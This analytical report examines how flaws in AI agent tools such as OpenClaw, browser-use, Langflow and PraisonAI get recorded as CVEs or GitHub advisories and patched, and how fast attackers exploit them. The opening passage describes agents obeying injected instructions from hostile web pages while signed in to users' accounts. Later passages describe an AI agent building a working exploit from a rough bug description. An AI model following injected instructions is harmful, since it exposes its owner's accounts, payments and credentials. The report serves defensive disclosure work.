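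A sensible division would make each party responsible for what it controls. The framework's maintainers should answer for the default permissions and for any check they advertise, such as the guard on settings. A company that builds a product should answer for the tools it combines, because only the company knows that the same agent reads strangers' web pages and customers' email. Model suppliers can't promise to prevent prompt injection, but they can publish how often each model version follows injected instructions in a standard test, so that developers can compare models on this as well as price.

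Users have some responsibility too. If the traveller attached the agent to a signed-in browser against OpenClaw's advice, they chose a documented, non-default setting, which the CVE rules advise CNAs not to treat as a vulnerability. Since most bookings need a login, OpenClaw could reduce the risk by asking the owner before the agent sends a message or makes a payment in a signed-in session. The owner could then see what the agent was about to do before deciding, although people who get too many such questions stop reading them.

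A company covered by the Cyber Resilience Act should not rely on a project's narrower definition of a vulnerability, because it would be hard to argue that an agent that obeys hostile pages has no "susceptibility" in the act's sense. A bank could therefore have to report an attack even if OpenClaw would close a report of it without action. The bank would then be asking maintainers to help with something they don't consider a flaw.

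### Fixes without notice

Critics' other accusation, that AI vendors fix flaws without telling anyone, is wrong as a general claim. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* lists published flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, including a command injection that Anthropic fixed in version 1.0.20 (CVE-2025-54795) and a data leak fixed in version 2.0.65 (CVE-2026-21852). Users install Claude Code on their own computers, so Anthropic needed them to update.

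The accusation is more plausible for hosted services, where the supplier can change a model or a filter on its own servers and users have nothing to install. Under the CVE rules, a CNA should disclose a flaw that could cause significant harm or that requires others to act or assess their risk. Disclosure is otherwise optional, so a supplier that considers a flaw minor can keep quiet without breaking the rules. Suppliers should rarely do so when an agent has access to accounts, because if it may have leaked a password before the flaw was fixed, the user still has to change that password.

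Unannounced model updates also confuse framework maintainers. A maintainer might fail to reproduce a reported prompt injection because the supplier has since updated the model, then close the report as mistaken. The attack could work again after the next update. Reports should give the exact model version and test date, and suppliers should keep old versions available long enough for maintainers to check the reports.

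Outsiders could test the accusation by running the same attacks against hosted agents every day. If an agent's resistance jumped overnight and the supplier announced nothing, that would indicate a silent fix, or at least a silent change. No record of such daily tests appears to cover the main suppliers, so it is unknown how common silent fixes are.

### Evidence that could settle it

In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) built a system of AI agents to sort AI-related CVEs from 2021 to 2025 into ordinary flaws, problems in the AI supply chain and attacks on the AI itself. This is useful for judging how well the existing categories describe what the CVE Program has accepted, but it doesn't cover what the program and the projects have turned away.

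To measure how much the present policies harm users, researchers would need the rejected reports. LangChain had as many as 165 in early December, and OpenClaw presumably has many more. An independent group could remove the personal details and sort the reports by whether they demonstrated real harm with default settings. The policies would be doing little harm if nearly all the rejected reports were noise or relied on deliberately unsafe setups, but a great deal if a third of them showed stolen data on an ordinary installation.

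A controlled experiment would test NVIDIA's argument more directly. Researchers could install the latest versions of several agents, with every known flaw patched, and run the same prompt injections against each. They could then repeat the test with stricter defaults, such as requiring approval before an agent sends anything to a new address. If the stricter defaults stopped most of the harm and the agents could still do useful tasks, such as booking a train, maintainers would have a specific flaw to fix and CNAs could assign it a CVE ID. If the harm continued in every configuration that people would actually want to use, the advocates of separate rules for agents would be right, because an ordinary vulnerability record would imply a fix that nobody could make.

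## Whether flaws in agent tools are recorded where users will see them

Users will hear about a flaw only if somebody records it where they or their software will look, even when everyone agrees that the flaw is real and a fix exists. In agent tools, one flaw may have several conflicting records while another has none that most users can find. The browser-use library has examples of both.

### One flaw in browser-use

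A developer can give browser-use a list of permitted sites to stop an agent from visiting any others. A web address can include a user name before the name of the site, and researchers at the security firm ARIMLABS.AI found by reading the source code that browser-use treated the user name as the site. An attacker could put a permitted site's name there and send the agent elsewhere, including to private services on the same computer. Browser Use corrected the check in version 0.1.45, and the flaw is recorded as CVE-2025-47241.

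GitHub's database soon had two advisories for the flaw. The first, dated 3 May 2025 and copied in GitLab's *GHSA-f54f-hr32-586f* (2025), had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. GitHub withdrew it two days later as a duplicate of the other, which has a score of 4.0 in GitLab's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025). The higher score is for an easy attack that exposes confidential data, while the lower one is for a difficult attack that exposes none. Either could be right, depending on whether the agent is signed in to anything, but a company that fixes critical flaws within days and medium ones within months might take months to fix this one if it used the lower score.

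The Python community's own advisory database did not list the flaw until 29 June 2026, almost 14 months later. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-300* (2026) gives it a score of 9.3, the same as the withdrawn advisory. A scanner that used only the Python database would have given no warning during those months. By June 2026 browser-use had reached version 0.12, so the record could help only people who had not updated for a year.

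Security companies' databases listed at least two other sets of browser-use flaws that had no CVE identifier. Snyk's *Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key* (2025) describes default settings that switched off some of the browser's protections and left its remote-control port open to the network, where an outsider could use it to run commands. Under the CVE rules, insecure defaults like these can qualify for an identifier. Snyk rates the flaw critical and dates the disclosure to 1 May 2025 and its own entry to 1 September. Version 0.1.41 fixed the flaw.

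Aikido's *browser-use is vulnerable to Path Traversal*, an entry from about June 2026, covers five problems that Browser Use fixed in version 0.12.7. One could let a hostile site write files outside the download folder. Another could make a tool that restarts failed tasks silently drop the list of permitted sites, a protection that had also failed a year earlier. Aikido marked the entry "Pre-CVE". It is unclear whether the flaws in either company's entry have since received identifiers. Snyk and Aikido customers could learn about the flaws from those companies, but other users would have had to read the release notes or update without knowing about the flaws.

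### OpenClaw's missing identifiers

OpenClaw had the same problem on a much larger scale. Gooding (2026) reports in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* that the project published more than 200 GitHub advisories within about three weeks of becoming famous, and that only some of them had CVE identifiers. Many concerned ways to bypass its command approvals, logins and lists of permitted users.

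VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and is also a CVE Numbering Authority, wanted to assign CVE identifiers to the flaws because its customers had been asking about them. It asked two OpenClaw maintainers about identifiers, and only one replied, writing, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks." VulnCheck then called "dibs" on 170 advisories, an informal way to tell other numbering authorities not to duplicate the work.

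MITRE, which oversees many of the numbering authorities, refused the request. It said dibs applied to individual vulnerabilities that met the program's criteria, and that having many advisories did not entitle anyone to claim a whole supplier. VulnCheck accepted that a mass request was probably the wrong format, and the request was closed.

MITRE had reason to be careful, since a company that reserves 170 flaws before examining them could keep others from working on them. But nobody else seems to have offered to do the work. Josh Bressers, a vice president at the security company Anchore, called MITRE's refusal needlessly pedantic.

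The refusal did not stop VulnCheck for long. Security engineer Jerry Gamblin used OpenClaw to build a page that compares the project's advisories with the CVE list every hour. On 11 March, his *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026) listed about 80 CVEs, more than half of them dated 5 March. GCVE's *CVE-2026-28452* (2026) lists VulnCheck as the assigner of one of the 5 March CVEs, and VulnCheck probably assigned most of the others. OpenClaw's own page listed 255 advisories at about that time, more than three times as many.

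VulnCheck continued to assign CVE identifiers one flaw at a time. GCVE's *CVE-2026-53843* (2026) records an identifier that VulnCheck published on 16 June for a flaw fixed in version 2026.5.26. If that version number is a release date, the identifier came three weeks after the fix. Other flaws still had no CVE identifier. The security company Kodem's summer listing, *openclaw vulnerabilities*, shows several high-severity flaws with only a GitHub number, including one that let commands skip an approval check.

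Assigning identifiers afterwards also creates extra work. When an outside authority publishes a CVE, GitHub imports it and may create a second advisory for a flaw the maintainer has already described. Somebody at GitHub then has to notice the duplication and withdraw one of them. Such duplication probably explains the first browser-use advisory. Corgea, another security company, lists several OpenClaw entries marked as duplicates.

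A project can avoid the delay by becoming its own CVE numbering authority. Freire (2025) recommends this to open-source maintainers in *Becoming a CVE Naming Authority for your project*, mainly as a defence against bogus CVEs from people using AI assistants. Freire works for Red Hat, which has long experience as one. OpenClaw has enough paid staff to consider it, and could then issue each identifier with the advisory. It would also be the first to decide what counts as a vulnerability, so its policy of closing reports that show only prompt injection would carry more weight than it does now.

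### What scanners and automatic alerts can find

According to Gooding, most of the security software that large organisations buy is built around CVE identifiers. That includes scanners, patch management systems and the programs that list a product's components. All of these may miss a flaw that has only a GitHub number.

GitHub's own alerts work differently. Its Dependabot service warns developers when their project depends on a vulnerable package, and it doesn't need a CVE. It does need GitHub to have reviewed the advisory. During a review, GitHub's staff match the flaw to a package in a registry, check which versions it affects and look for duplicates. A flaw can therefore trigger one kind of warning and not the other:

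| Record of the flaw | Scanner that relies on CVEs | Dependabot |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer's advisory that GitHub hasn't reviewed, no CVE | No alert | No alert |
| Reviewed GitHub advisory, no CVE | Usually no alert | Alert |
| CVE that GitHub hasn't reviewed | Alert if the record identifies the product | No alert |
| CVE and reviewed GitHub advisory | Alert if the record identifies the product | Alert |
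| Entry in a security company's own database | Alert only for that company's customers | No alert |

Neither system helps someone who runs OpenClaw at home much. Dependabot checks the components of software projects on GitHub, and few home users have a vulnerability scanner. Home users depend on update notices in the program or on the news, so whether OpenClaw displays a clear warning matters more to them than the argument over identifiers.

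Most of OpenClaw's flaws seem to have reached Dependabot eventually. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal et al., 2026) counted 629 reviewed advisories for OpenClaw in GitHub's database as of 23 September, more than for any other project. TensorFlow, Google's much older machine-learning library, came second with 421. The maintainer who said that GitHub advisories were enough was therefore partly right, since they were enough for developers who use GitHub's alerts but not for a bank whose scanner looks only for CVEs.

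### The review queue at GitHub

GitHub reviews only a small share of the advisories in its database. *A Glimpse of Vulnerability Disclosure Behaviors and Practices Using GitHub Projects* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2024) counted 213,594 unreviewed advisories as of April 2024. Using earlier data, the paper calculated that GitHub reviewed an average of 5.89 a day. At that rate, GitHub would have needed about 95 years to review the 201,687 waiting in November 2023, even if no more arrived. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025), a fuller paper from the same university, adds that anyone can read an unreviewed advisory, so attackers may learn of a flaw while the projects that depend on the code get no alert.

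The second study, *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026), found much the same proportions. GitHub had reviewed 23,563 (8.2%) of the study's 288,604 advisories, which dated from 2019 to August 2025.

But most of the unreviewed advisories will never become reviewed ones. All 265,041 of them in the second study came from the NVD, which covers every kind of software, from phones to factory equipment. GitHub calls the word "unreviewed" a bit of a misnomer, because its analysts have looked at many of these records and found that they don't concern a package in a registry it supports. The 95-year estimate is therefore a poor measure of how long an agent project has to wait for a review, and the 8% figure doesn't mean that GitHub ignores 92% of the flaws in open-source packages.

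By GitHub's count, maintainers had published 12,247 advisories on their own projects' pages by the end of 2024, but only 5,311 of these, or 43%, had become reviewed advisories. Some of the others may be among the unreviewed records, since any that received a CVE identifier could have come back to GitHub through the NVD. Many probably concern programs that people download directly instead of through a registry. This is worrying for small agent tools because a tool server shared only as a GitHub project could easily be one of these programs, and an advisory on its page would not trigger a Dependabot alert.

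For flaws that GitHub does review, the route makes a large difference. Segal and colleagues measured the time between the release of a fix and GitHub's review, using advisories published after June 2022. The median was two days when the maintainer had published an advisory on GitHub, and 28 days when the information came from the NVD. They describe the average wait, T, with a simple model of a queue:

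T = 1/(μ₁ − λ) + p/μ₂

Here λ is the number of advisories that arrive each day (3.413), μ₁ is the number GitHub can review each day (3.433), and p is the share that go through the NVD first (47.4%). Advisories that go through the NVD first wait an extra 1/μ₂ on average, or about 167 days. The first part of the formula comes to 50 days and the second to 79, so the average wait is 129 days. If only 10% went through the NVD first, the average would fall to about 67 days. These averages are much longer than the medians because a few advisories wait for years.

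The formula also suggests that GitHub had little spare capacity. With these numbers, it could review less than 1% more advisories than it received, and in such a queue the wait grows without limit as arrivals approach capacity. Segal and colleagues chose the rates to match the observed waits, so the margin is not a direct measure of GitHub's staffing. Still, a system like this would probably struggle with a sudden surge in advisories.

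According to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026), private vulnerability reports on the site rose from about 550 a week in January 2026 to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. Advisories on projects' own pages rose from about 650 a week to more than 5,000. GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May, over five times its usual number, but still fell behind. Reviews began to take about a week, and later a significant share took several weeks.

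Maintainers cause part of the delay. GitHub can check a complete advisory in a few minutes, but many advisories leave out the affected versions or give the project's name instead of the package's name in the registry. GitHub's staff then have to work out the details from the code and its release history. A wrong package name can prevent the alert from being sent. These mistakes are easy to fix, and the security training that GitHub already gives to projects such as OpenClaw would be a good place to address them.

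Newer data suggest that the faster route has helped. In a comparison group largely from 2026, Segal and colleagues found that 80% of reviewed advisories came through maintainers' own GitHub pages, up from 44% between July 2022 and August 2025. The average time from first publication to review fell from 35 days to 19 during a record surge, probably in part because more maintainers published their own advisories. Some alerts still arrived several weeks late in May, but the improvement supports asking agent projects to publish on GitHub first.

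### One list or several

Alexandre Dulaunoy, who leads security research at CIRCL, would go further and stop treating CVE as the central list. In a discussion that Gooding quotes, he asks why anyone needs a CVE identifier when a documented GitHub advisory already exists. He would treat all sources as equal and doesn't think it matters much if one authority contradicts another. Leonardo Lanzi, who heads the Italian response team GARR-CERT, supports him, arguing that a single list is a single point of failure.

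Some existing practice supports them. In March, Germany's federal cybersecurity office published a warning about OpenClaw, and the copy at CIRCL (2026) links directly to the project's GitHub advisories. CIRCL also runs GCVE, a numbering system in which several organisations can issue identifiers independently.

Bressers also expects the field to move in this direction, and says the more mature security teams already use other identifiers regularly. But he sees many groups that "disregard anything that isn't a CVE", which he calls an annoying reality. If he is right, the OpenClaw users who most needed a CVE in March worked for organisations with the least flexible procedures, and a better system in a few years would not have helped them.

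The browser-use flaw also shows a problem with equal sources that Dulaunoy doesn't address. A security team that finds scores of 9.3 and 4.0 for the same flaw has to investigate or pick one. Several sources can work if each record lists the flaw's other identifiers, so that software can combine the records, and if somebody explains large disagreements. OSV already does the first for many open-source packages. Until most commercial scanners do the same, agent projects should request a CVE from GitHub for every serious flaw, which takes little effort.

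### Records without a product name

A CVE identifier helps only if a scanner can match its record to a product, which requires the record to include a standard, machine-readable name for the product. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on such names, says a "huge and growing percentage" of new CVE records don't have one.

Agent projects make this harder by changing their names. OpenClaw was first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. Gamblin's *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* shows that one early CVE, for a high-severity flaw in the sandbox, still lists both the supplier and the product as "clawdbot". Another lists the product as OpenClaw but the package as Clawdbot. The tracker therefore recommends searching under all three names, which an automatic scanner probably won't do.

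The NVD used to fill in missing product names, but it can no longer keep up with submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. In April 2026, NIST announced that it would stop routinely adding details to every record. It now gives priority to flaws listed in the KEV catalog and to flaws in software that federal agencies use or that the government defines as critical. A flaw in an agent framework popular with hobbyists might not qualify until attackers had used it. In many cases, the product name will therefore be missing unless whoever assigns the CVE supplies it.

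In August, NIST asked the public how it should modernise the National Vulnerability Database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, proposing four structural changes to the whole CVE system. They argue that the changes are needed because AI-driven threats are outpacing the old way of managing vulnerabilities.

CISA, which pays for the CVE Program, published its own plan on 23 September. According to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), the agency wants to move from a "Growth Era" to a "Quality Era" by improving governance, participation, data systems and the content of records. The program had published more than 67,000 CVEs in 2026 by mid-September, or about 260 a day. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 for the full year.

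Many more identifiers could follow. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that its scanning programme had sent maintainers 5,087 findings, which had led to 733 CVE or GitHub identifiers so far. Anthropic has also been a CVE numbering authority since 28 July (Callahan, *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*). Its scope includes the software and open-source projects it develops or maintains. In August, the CVE Board set up a small group to consider how the CVE program should handle scope, duplicates and credit when AI finds the flaws.

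Specialists mostly support CISA's aims but doubt its plan. Alrich told Starks that nothing in it would solve the problem of missing product names. Caitlin Condon, VulnCheck's research chief, called it a basis for a future framework and pointed out that the program could already calculate many of the proposed measures of success but doesn't publish them. Both criticisms seem fair. Requiring every new CVE to include a machine-readable product name, at least for packages in a public registry, would help users of agent tools more than general improvements in governance. The rule would add little work because registry names are unique and easy to look up.

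### Who should run the CVE Program

Some doubts about the plan come from doubts about CISA. The contract for running the CVE Program nearly ended in 2025 before a last-minute extension, and the agency's budget has since been cut. If the program stopped, new flaws in agent tools would still get GitHub advisories, but scanners that rely on CVEs would gradually stop finding new problems.

One proposal would write CISA's role in the cyber vulnerability program into law. As of June, supporters planned to add it to the annual US defence bill for 2027 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could make it harder for the program to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). It is unclear whether the final bill will include the amendment.

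The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes a global catalogue with more open governance, and asks other countries to share the cost that the United States has always paid alone. CISA has argued against moving the CVE program to another body, saying that private operators would have conflicts of interest. That objection has some merit, since several of the companies that want better CVE data also sell it, but it applies less to a catalogue that several governments fund together.

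For agent tools, stable funding matters more than which body provides it. A law could meet the officials' objection by guaranteeing the money and letting the program set the rules for records. Congress would be unwise to write a definition of "vulnerability" into the law while the program is still working out how to treat prompt injection.

### Measurements that would settle the question

Nobody appears to have published what share of security fixes in agent tools get a record. Existing counts, including Safety's count of advisories for AI packages, cover only flaws that somebody has already written up. Researchers could instead go through a year of releases from 20 agent frameworks and browser tools and identify every change that fixed a security flaw. AI tools would make that much less work than it used to be. For each fix, they could check whether it had a GitHub advisory, a GitHub review,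 a CVE identifier and a correct package name. This would also show whether small tool servers do as badly as GitHub's 43% figure suggests.

A second test would compare the scanners' warnings. Researchers could install old versions of the same tools, run Dependabot and several commercial scanners on them daily, and record when each first reported a new flaw. If flaws with only a GitHub number triggered alerts about as often and as quickly as those with a CVE, Dulaunoy would be right and OpenClaw's maintainers could stop worrying about identifiers. If most scanners missed the flaws without CVEs, funders could pay for a few people to assign CVEs to agent tools. The cost would be modest, judging by how many CVEs the Erlang foundation's small team handles.

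Without waiting for either test, CISA could publish each month the share of new CVE records that contain a machine-readable product name, with a separate figure for open-source packages. Manufacturers that have to check their components under EU law could use these figures to judge how far to trust a database search that finds nothing.

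## Whether fixes can reach users before attackers act

A public record of a flaw reaches attackers at the same time as users, and attackers often act on it sooner. Whether a fix arrives in time depends on four intervals:

| Interval | Who controls it | What often lengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Report to fix | The maintainer, with help from the researcher | Nobody has time to read the report |
| Fix to release | Whoever may publish new versions | The fix waits for the next planned version |
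| Release to public notice | The maintainer, and the authority that assigns the CVE identifier | A queue for identifiers |
| Notice to update | Whoever runs the software | The owner misses the notice or tests the update for weeks |

GitHub can lengthen the third interval even when a maintainer works quickly. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, says GitHub used to assign a CVE identifier in two or three days but was taking three to four weeks by August (Willison, 2026). He now publishes fixes marked "CVE-PENDING".

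The notice can also come out before the release, which lets everyone read about the flaw before anyone can install a fix. This happened in March 2026 to Langflow, an open-source program for building agents on a visual canvas.

### Langflow, PraisonAI and Flowise

Langflow lets people publish an agent that strangers can use without logging in. The flaw CVE-2026-33017 also let strangers run their own code on the server. The project published its advisory at 20:05 UTC on 17 March. Within hours, the security company Sysdig put decoy copies of Langflow online to attract attackers, and its report *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) describes what happened to them.

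The first attempt came 20 hours after the advisory. Sysdig had found no public attack code by then, so the attackers had probably worked from the advisory's description. The earliest ones ran a harmless command to test whether the attack worked. Just under 25 hours after the advisory, another attacker broke into a decoy system, not a real user's, and began copying the keys and passwords stored there. CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog on 25 March, which means it had evidence of real attacks, but it did not publish a number of victims.

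Companies had little chance of keeping up. Scanners that rely on CVEs had nothing to match until the CVE record came out on 20 March, about 37 hours after the first attempt. There was also no release that fixed the flaw. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, reported on 26 March that the release notes, the NVD and GitHub's database all listed version 1.8.2 as the fix, but public attack code still worked when they ran it against that version. Only the nightly build, a test version, was safe. The maintainers quickly corrected the records, but according to the security company Penligent, version 1.9.0 did not reach PyPI until 14 April, 28 days after the advisory.

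CISA had told federal agencies to apply mitigations or stop using Langflow by 8 April, six days before they could install a fixed release, according to the copy of its entry at GCVE (2026). In the 21 May version of the official CVE record, MITRE's *Langflow has Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026), CISA's addition still linked to Langflow 1.8.2 as the patch. An administrator who followed that link would have installed vulnerable software and believed it was fixed.

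PraisonAI was targeted even faster, although it is a much smaller project, with about 7,100 GitHub stars. An old server program in the framework had its login check switched off, so anyone who could reach it could list the owner's agents and start them. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-44338*, reports that the advisory appeared at 13:56 UTC on 11 May and that the first request aimed at the flaw came three hours and 44 minutes later. When the advisory appeared, the newest version on PyPI was still vulnerable.

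These requests were closer to scanning, though SecurityWeek's *Hackers Targeted PraisonAI Vulnerability Hours After Disclosure* called them exploitation attempts. The program requested the list of agents and received it, which proved that the flaw was there. It never sent the second request, which would have started the agents. Clark thinks it was recording vulnerable servers for somebody to attack later.

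Flowise, another visual tool for building agents, is the opposite case. Its maintainers fixed CVE-2025-59528, a flaw with the maximum severity score, in September 2025. VulnCheck first saw attacks on its decoy network more than six months later, all from one IP address. On the day it reported them, it counted 12,000 to 15,000 copies of Flowise on the public internet, according to Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution*. It is unclear how many of those copies were still vulnerable.

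| | Langflow | PraisonAI | Flowise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice | 17 March 2026 | 11 May 2026 | More than six months before the first observed attack |
| Fixed release | 28 days after the notice | Not yet on PyPI at the time of the notice | September 2025 |
| First observed activity | 20 hours after the notice | 3 hours 44 minutes after the notice | More than six months after the fix |
| Kind of activity | Attackers ran code and took credentials from decoys | A scanner confirmed the flaw | Attacks on decoys from one address |

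These are the first known attacks, and earlier ones may have gone unnoticed. Attackers may also have taken longer to exploit Flowise because they needed an access token, which Langflow did not require. Defenders had time to patch Flowise, as Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck told SecurityWeek. Langflow's maintainers could have helped most by publishing a release with only this fix before the advisory.

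### Fixes that miss the release

Langflow's mistake seems to be common. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, searches for what he calls "backport gaps", where maintainers have fixed a flaw in the main code but never copied the fix into the latest release. His scans had produced thousands of results when Bressers (2026) interviewed him for *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*. Nisimi didn't say in the interview how many he had confirmed by hand, so the number of real flaws may be much lower.

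Attackers could easily copy the method. Maintainers often cite a GitHub advisory number in the note that accompanies a fix, so anyone can search for those notes and check whether the latest release includes the fix. Nisimi found that most maintainers knew they were fixing a security flaw. They left the fix out of the release because they copied fixes by hand or forgot to use an automatic system they had built.

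It is unclear whether Nisimi's results include any agent frameworks or browser tools. OpenClaw is worth checking because it maintains a slower release line that needs its own copy of each fix. Projects could prevent most of these gaps by automatically running the original attack against the finished package before the advisory comes out. Engelberg and Ouzan ran a similar test by hand, and an automatic one would have caught the error in Langflow 1.8.2.

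### The rumour of a bug

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, thinks attackers now need much less than an advisory to build an attack. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a flaw in an OCaml web library that somebody had reported to him privately. He gave an AI agent the affected code and a rough description of the kind of mistake to look for. It found several related flaws and built a working attack on a test server in under a minute. He then posted his fix publicly for others to review. Within about ten minutes, strangers were trying that kind of attack on his website.

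Embargoes rest on the assumption that attackers can't do much without the details of a flaw. Madhavapeddy argues that an agent can work out the details from a rough idea of where to look, which an odd code change or a question on a mailing list can provide. Langflow may be an example. Five weeks before its advisory, *depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow* (Levin, 2026) described a critical flaw in the same part of the program. That showed readers where to look, even if the advisory was for a different flaw.

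Some of Madhavapeddy's evidence is weaker than his argument. Automated programs constantly try this type of attack on websites, so the ten-minute gap could be a coincidence. His server's logs from the previous month would help rule that out. He also cites a Google report in which the average time from patch to attack has fallen to minus seven days. That average covers only flaws that attackers used, and a few exploited secretly for months could pull it below zero, so it does not show that attacks usually come before the patch.

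He also cites a 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which an agent running GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given their descriptions and 7% without them. This arguably supports embargoes, since the gap of 80 percentage points is roughly how much secrecy helped against GPT-4. But the gap shrinks as models get better at finding flaws without a description, and current models are far better at this than GPT-4. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz used newer models to find a serious flaw in PHP, the language behind much of the web, and had a working attack against the publishing system Drupal the next day. If attackers can do the same, an embargo mainly delays the fix.

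### What the PHP leak adds

The PHP case is also the best recent test of an embargo, because the embargo held for eight weeks and then failed publicly. According to the timeline Willison reproduces, Wiz reported its findings on 24 August, and the PHP project planned to release fixes on 22 October. On 20 October, two CVE identifiers began circulating online without technical details. PHP announced the upcoming release and moved it a day earlier. Another security company, Calif, then mistakenly published a video of its working attack. Copies spread, and people were sharing attack code before the fixed versions came out.

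Supporters of embargoes can point to the eight weeks without any known attack, during which at least two outside companies knew about the flaws. Exploits followed within about a day after the secret got out. If PHP had published everything in August, its users would have faced those exploits with no fix to install. The leaked identifiers alone don't seem to have been enough for attackers, since the PHP Foundation says the video sped up their work. This is some evidence against the strongest version of Madhavapeddy's claim.

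The timeline also supports a shorter embargo. PHP did not acknowledge the reports until 21 September, so half of the eight weeks passed before anyone began developing the fix. OCaml says its security team still accepts private reports and decides case by case whether to keep a flaw secret. That seems better than abandoning embargoes, as long as the secrecy lasts only while somebody is working on the fix.

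### Faster fixes and automatic updates

Madhavapeddy's proposals include private development, continuous releases and "virtual patching", according to a reader's comment on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026). In virtual patching, a company that carries a website's traffic blocks the attack before it reaches the unpatched server. This can protect a public Langflow server within hours, but not an assistant on a home computer whose traffic doesn't go through such a company.

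Developing fixes in private is practical for small teams. Willison and a colleague, Alex Garcia, spent almost a week fixing a batch of flaws in the data-publishing tool Datasette in a shared private copy of the code. For most of the flaws, one of them wrote a test that showed the flaw and the other wrote the fix. But fewer people can review changes made in private, which is why Madhavapeddy had posted his in public.

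PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, argues that AI also helps maintainers understand reports, write patches and deploy fixes much faster. It warns, however, that acting on a secret flaw can reveal it. A project that suddenly closes part of its code or publishes an unexplained release gives attackers a hint, so it should have the release ready before it does anything visible.

Automatic updates would save the most time. Google builds small updates into Chrome so that fixes reach users directly. Madhavapeddy can't do this for OCaml because he doesn't control the computers that run it. OpenClaw is a finished program, so it could offer automatic security updates to home users, but a fix to a framework inside a bank's product doesn't take effect until the bank installs it. Automatic updates would also make a stolen publishing account more dangerous, since a malicious release would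 reach everyone at once.

For that reason, some companies wait before installing new versions of libraries. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026) recommends waiting a week, which it says could stop most malicious releases. But a company that waited a week to install PraisonAI's fix would have been exposed for days after the scanner arrived. The sensible compromise is to skip the wait when a release fixes a published flaw that outsiders can reach, after checking that the release came from the project.

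In *The Day After the Zero-Days*, Provos (2026) doubts that faster patching can keep up with AI and prefers to redesign software so that whole kinds of flaw stop mattering. PraisonAI is partial evidence for his view. Its newer server accepts connections only from the same computer by default. If the old one had done the same, the scanner could not have reached most copies, however slowly their owners updated. Safe defaults protect people who never read an advisory, though they won't remove every flaw.

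### Agent servers and their keys

Maintainers of agent tools publish new versions very often, which makes the last interval harder to shorten. OpenClaw's two fixes to its settings guard, for instance, came in quick succession. Frequent releases get fixes out quickly, but an owner who sees several updates a week may stop checking which ones are urgent.

Many users run their own copies of these tools, so each has to install updates separately. Sysdig notes that data science teams run many Langflow servers and may not follow their company's usual patching schedule. Some teams leave their servers open to the internet so that colleagues or customers can reach them, which also lets scanners find them.

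Updating late is riskier when a server stores credentials. A typical Langflow server holds keys for model providers, cloud accounts and databases. If an attacker copied them on 18 March, installing version 1.9.0 in April would have fixed the vulnerability but left the stolen keys working. Sysdig advises owners of exposed servers to replace their keys as well as update. Clark gives PraisonAI's users similar advice and tells them to check their bills from model providers since 11 May, because an attacker could have run their agents repeatedly. Advisories for agent tools should tell users which keys to replace, since many will assume that updating is enough.

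### How long users take to update

There seem to be no public figures on how quickly people update agent frameworks or browser tools. Data on other business software suggest that people are slow to update. Sysdig puts the median time for organisations to install a patch at about 20 days. Orca Security found that 77% of organisations leave serious flaws in their containers (packaged copies of software) for more than 90 days. Its sample covered 1,079 organisations in the United States and Europe (Williams, 2026, *Orca Security flags AI secrets & supply chain gaps*).

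Datadog found that the median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version, up from 215 days a year earlier. This figure includes updates with no security purpose, so it overstates the delay for urgent fixes. Dependencies were 172 days behind for teams that released their own software daily and 295 days behind for teams that released less than once a month. All three companies sell security products and draw their data largely from their own customers, who probably pay more attention to security than the average agent owner.

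A rough calculation shows how large the gap is. Suppose that Langflow had published a fixed release with its advisory, and that owners installed it at a steady rate, with half of them finished after 20 days. If t is the number of days since the advisory, the share who have updated is:

1 − 2^(−t/20)

The share would be about 3% after 20 hours, when the first attempt arrived, and about 0.5% after three hours and 44 minutes, the delay in PraisonAI's case. Reducing the median from 20 days to five would raise the 20-hour share only to about 11%. Automatic updates and safe defaults would therefore protect more people than adding or removing a few days of secrecy.

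### A test of earlier notice

Earlier notice can still help owners who can't update at once. Langflow's users could have blocked outside access to the public agents on the first evening, without waiting for a release. Earlier notice helps defenders more than attackers if the hours by which it speeds up owners' updating or disconnecting the vulnerable part exceed the hours by which it speeds up the first attack.

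Large projects could measure whether advance notice helps fixes reach users before attackers act. OpenClaw publishes enough advisories to run such a test. It could announce a random half of its moderate-severity fixes two days early, giving only the severity and release time, and announce the other half on release. Researchers could use decoys to record the first working attack on each flaw, counting scans separately, and check public servers every hour to see how many were still vulnerable. These checks would miss home computers that don't accept outside connections, but OpenClaw could use its update downloads to estimate how many of those were still vulnerable.

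Whether advance notice helps depends on the share of copies still vulnerable when the first working attack arrives. If that share were clearly lower for fixes announced in advance, projects should give early notice even if they lose some secrecy. If attackers used the two days of notice to find the flaws and most owners did nothing, projects should keep quiet until the release is ready. PHP's leak cannot settle this, because the announcement and the video came out within hours of each other.

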